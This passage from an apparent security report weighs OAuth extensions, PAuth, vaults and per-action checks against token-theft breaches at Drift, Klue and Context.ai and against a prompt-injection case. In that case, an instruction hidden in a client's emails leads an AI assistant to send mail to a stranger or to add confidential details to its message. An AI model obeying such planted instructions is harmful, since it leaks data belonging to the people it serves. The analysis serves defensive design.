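| Key-bound tokens | Not named in either document |
| Extensions to the authorisation rules | Optional |

The ban on forwarding tokens prevents a tool server from reusing a client's token elsewhere. But the server then needs its own token for the mail or file service, so a remote tool server with many users may become a token store.

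An agent can also start with a narrow scope and ask for more. For the invoice, the assistant could begin with permission to read files and request permission to send mail only when it needs to send something. Each new request should include the scopes the assistant asked for earlier, so that it keeps them. Its access can therefore keep growing as it does different jobs, and permission to send mail still covers any recipient.

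Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists six changes to authorisation in this version. One is meant to stop a hostile authorization server from tricking a client into handing over a code or token issued by an honest server. Clients must now check the sender's identity if the reply includes it, but authorization servers are only advised to include it. In *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, Tigera considers all six changes worthwhile but notes that agent identity, decisions about each request, delegation and audit remain outside the specification. Tigera is a security vendor, but the specification supports its main point, because a server that follows all these rules may still accept a request to email a stranger.

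### Would the proposals have changed the breaches?

Nobody has tested the proposals against these cases. The conclusions below are inferences from the published accounts, and they assume that Salesforce, Google and the mail service would have enforced each proposal.

| Proposal | Drift | Klue | Context.ai | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-bound tokens | Yes, if the keys were out of reach | Partly at best | Yes, if the keys were out of reach | No |
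| Tokens naming user and agent | Clearer logs at most | Clearer logs at most | Clearer logs | Clearer logs |
| PAuth | Poor fit | Poor fit | Probably | Usually, if the user answers carefully |
| Vault | Only if the intruder could not use it | Probably not | Only if the intruder could not use it | No |
| Check at each action | Could have limited the theft | Could have limited the theft | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules |

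#### Copied tokens at Drift and Context.ai

In both breaches the attackers used copied tokens, the problem that key-bound tokens address. But the attackers had also entered each provider's AWS environment, and neither Salesloft nor Context.ai has published enough about its storage to show whether separate keys would have been safe there.

If the tokens had been bound to keys that never left Context.ai's environment, closing that environment would also have made the copied tokens useless, weeks before the company realised that anyone had taken them.

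PAuth would have removed the standing permission at Context.ai, provided Google had adopted it. The Vercel employee would have permitted only the work requested instead of granting "Allow All", and an intruder could not have signed new requests in the employee's name. For websites that do not adopt PAuth, Sharma and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that checks each call and holds the OAuth tokens. An intruder who took over that intermediary would be in much the same position as the intruder at Context.ai.

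#### Code inside Klue's service

The code that Klue's attacker added to the integration service might have been able to copy the keys as well as the tokens, or use the keys without copying them. It could probably have used a vault too, because the service would have had legitimate access to it.

If the tokens had been bound to keys that nobody could copy, the attacker would at least have had to work through Klue's own systems, and Klue could have stopped the thefts by shutting the service down. But the requests would have come from Klue's usual network addresses. That could have made the theft harder for customers to notice, because unfamiliar addresses were one of the signs that Obsidian found in their logs.

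#### Integrations without a user's request

PAuth suits neither Drift nor Klue, because both products worked in the background and no employee wrote a request for each action. A fixed rule would be more practical. If Drift needed only to look up contacts and create sales leads, Salesforce could have blocked it from exporting support cases. This would have protected the text of Cloudflare's support cases, including the tokens in it. Ordinary permissions already blocked some of the attacker's requests at Klue.

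Salesforce itself would have to apply such a rule, because a thief with a copied token would bypass any check in front of the chatbot.

#### The planted instruction

In the invoice example, both PAuth and a rule limiting recipients to clients would detect the email to a stranger, PAuth because the employee never asked for it. But an instruction hidden in the client's previous emails might lead the assistant to add confidential details to its covering message, which would go to the correct address. The recipient rule would allow this, and PAuth would depend on the employee reading the message before approving it.

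The MCP requirement that servers reject tokens meant for other servers would not have changed any of the four cases, because the thieves used Salesforce tokens at Salesforce and a Google token at Google. A misled assistant also uses each token with the service it was meant for.

### Would existing OAuth be enough?

In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) argues that agents need established OAuth practice applied consistently rather than a fundamentally new model. Agents make background access, expiring credentials and requests for extra permission more common, but companies have dealt with these for many years, and many already have systems for handling them.

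This argument is strong as far as stolen tokens are concerned, because key-bound and on-behalf-of tokens are extensions of OAuth, and narrower scopes and shorter lifetimes require nothing new. Even some who propose new systems accept part of the argument. Prakash calls OAuth the better choice when a person logs in to services within one organisation, and South finds that it works well within one organisation if the agent acts while the user is present.

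The argument is weaker for misled agents. One OAuth extension lets a permission include exact values, such as a payment of $100 to Bob, but Sharma and colleagues point out that each call then needs its own permission. The extension also cannot express "a quarter of my balance" before anyone knows the balance. A company could use existing OAuth to ask the employee about every email, but employees would probably start approving the requests by reflex.

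#### Adoption so far

Many companies do not yet use OAuth for agents as Tabata recommends. WorkOS (2026) reports that many MCP implementations still omit two required steps, naming the target server and checking that a token was meant for it. The rule on naming the server dates from June 2025. According to a figure cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, which are needed for useful on-behalf-of records.

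There are some signs of improvement. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers in which none required authentication. In the 2026 survey of nearly 8,000 live servers, about 59% required some credential. The two may have covered different kinds of server, so the change could be smaller than it looks. When the July specification appeared, Anthropic was rolling out support for it across its Claude products. Descope, another login company, notes that the specification also adds an official extension for authorisation managed by the employer. The extension could help with unapproved products like Context.ai's office suite, but only where the connected services support it.

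Key-bound tokens became a standard in September 2023. WorkOS reports that the social network Bluesky requires them for every authorised request, and that a security standard for banking accepts them as one of two ways to tie a token to its holder. WorkOS also says that MCP recommends them. The July documents do not recommend them by name, though they tell developers to follow OAuth's best practices. A draft from the IETF (2026) would extend key-binding to MCP and other kinds of connection, but no one is required to follow it.

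The evidence for PAuth, AIP and Zhu and Wang's system comes from their designers' own tests. PAuth can at least be introduced gradually, because each service can enable it independently. If only the mail service enabled it, that service would flag an email to a stranger, but the file service would still let a misled assistant open every document the employee can read.
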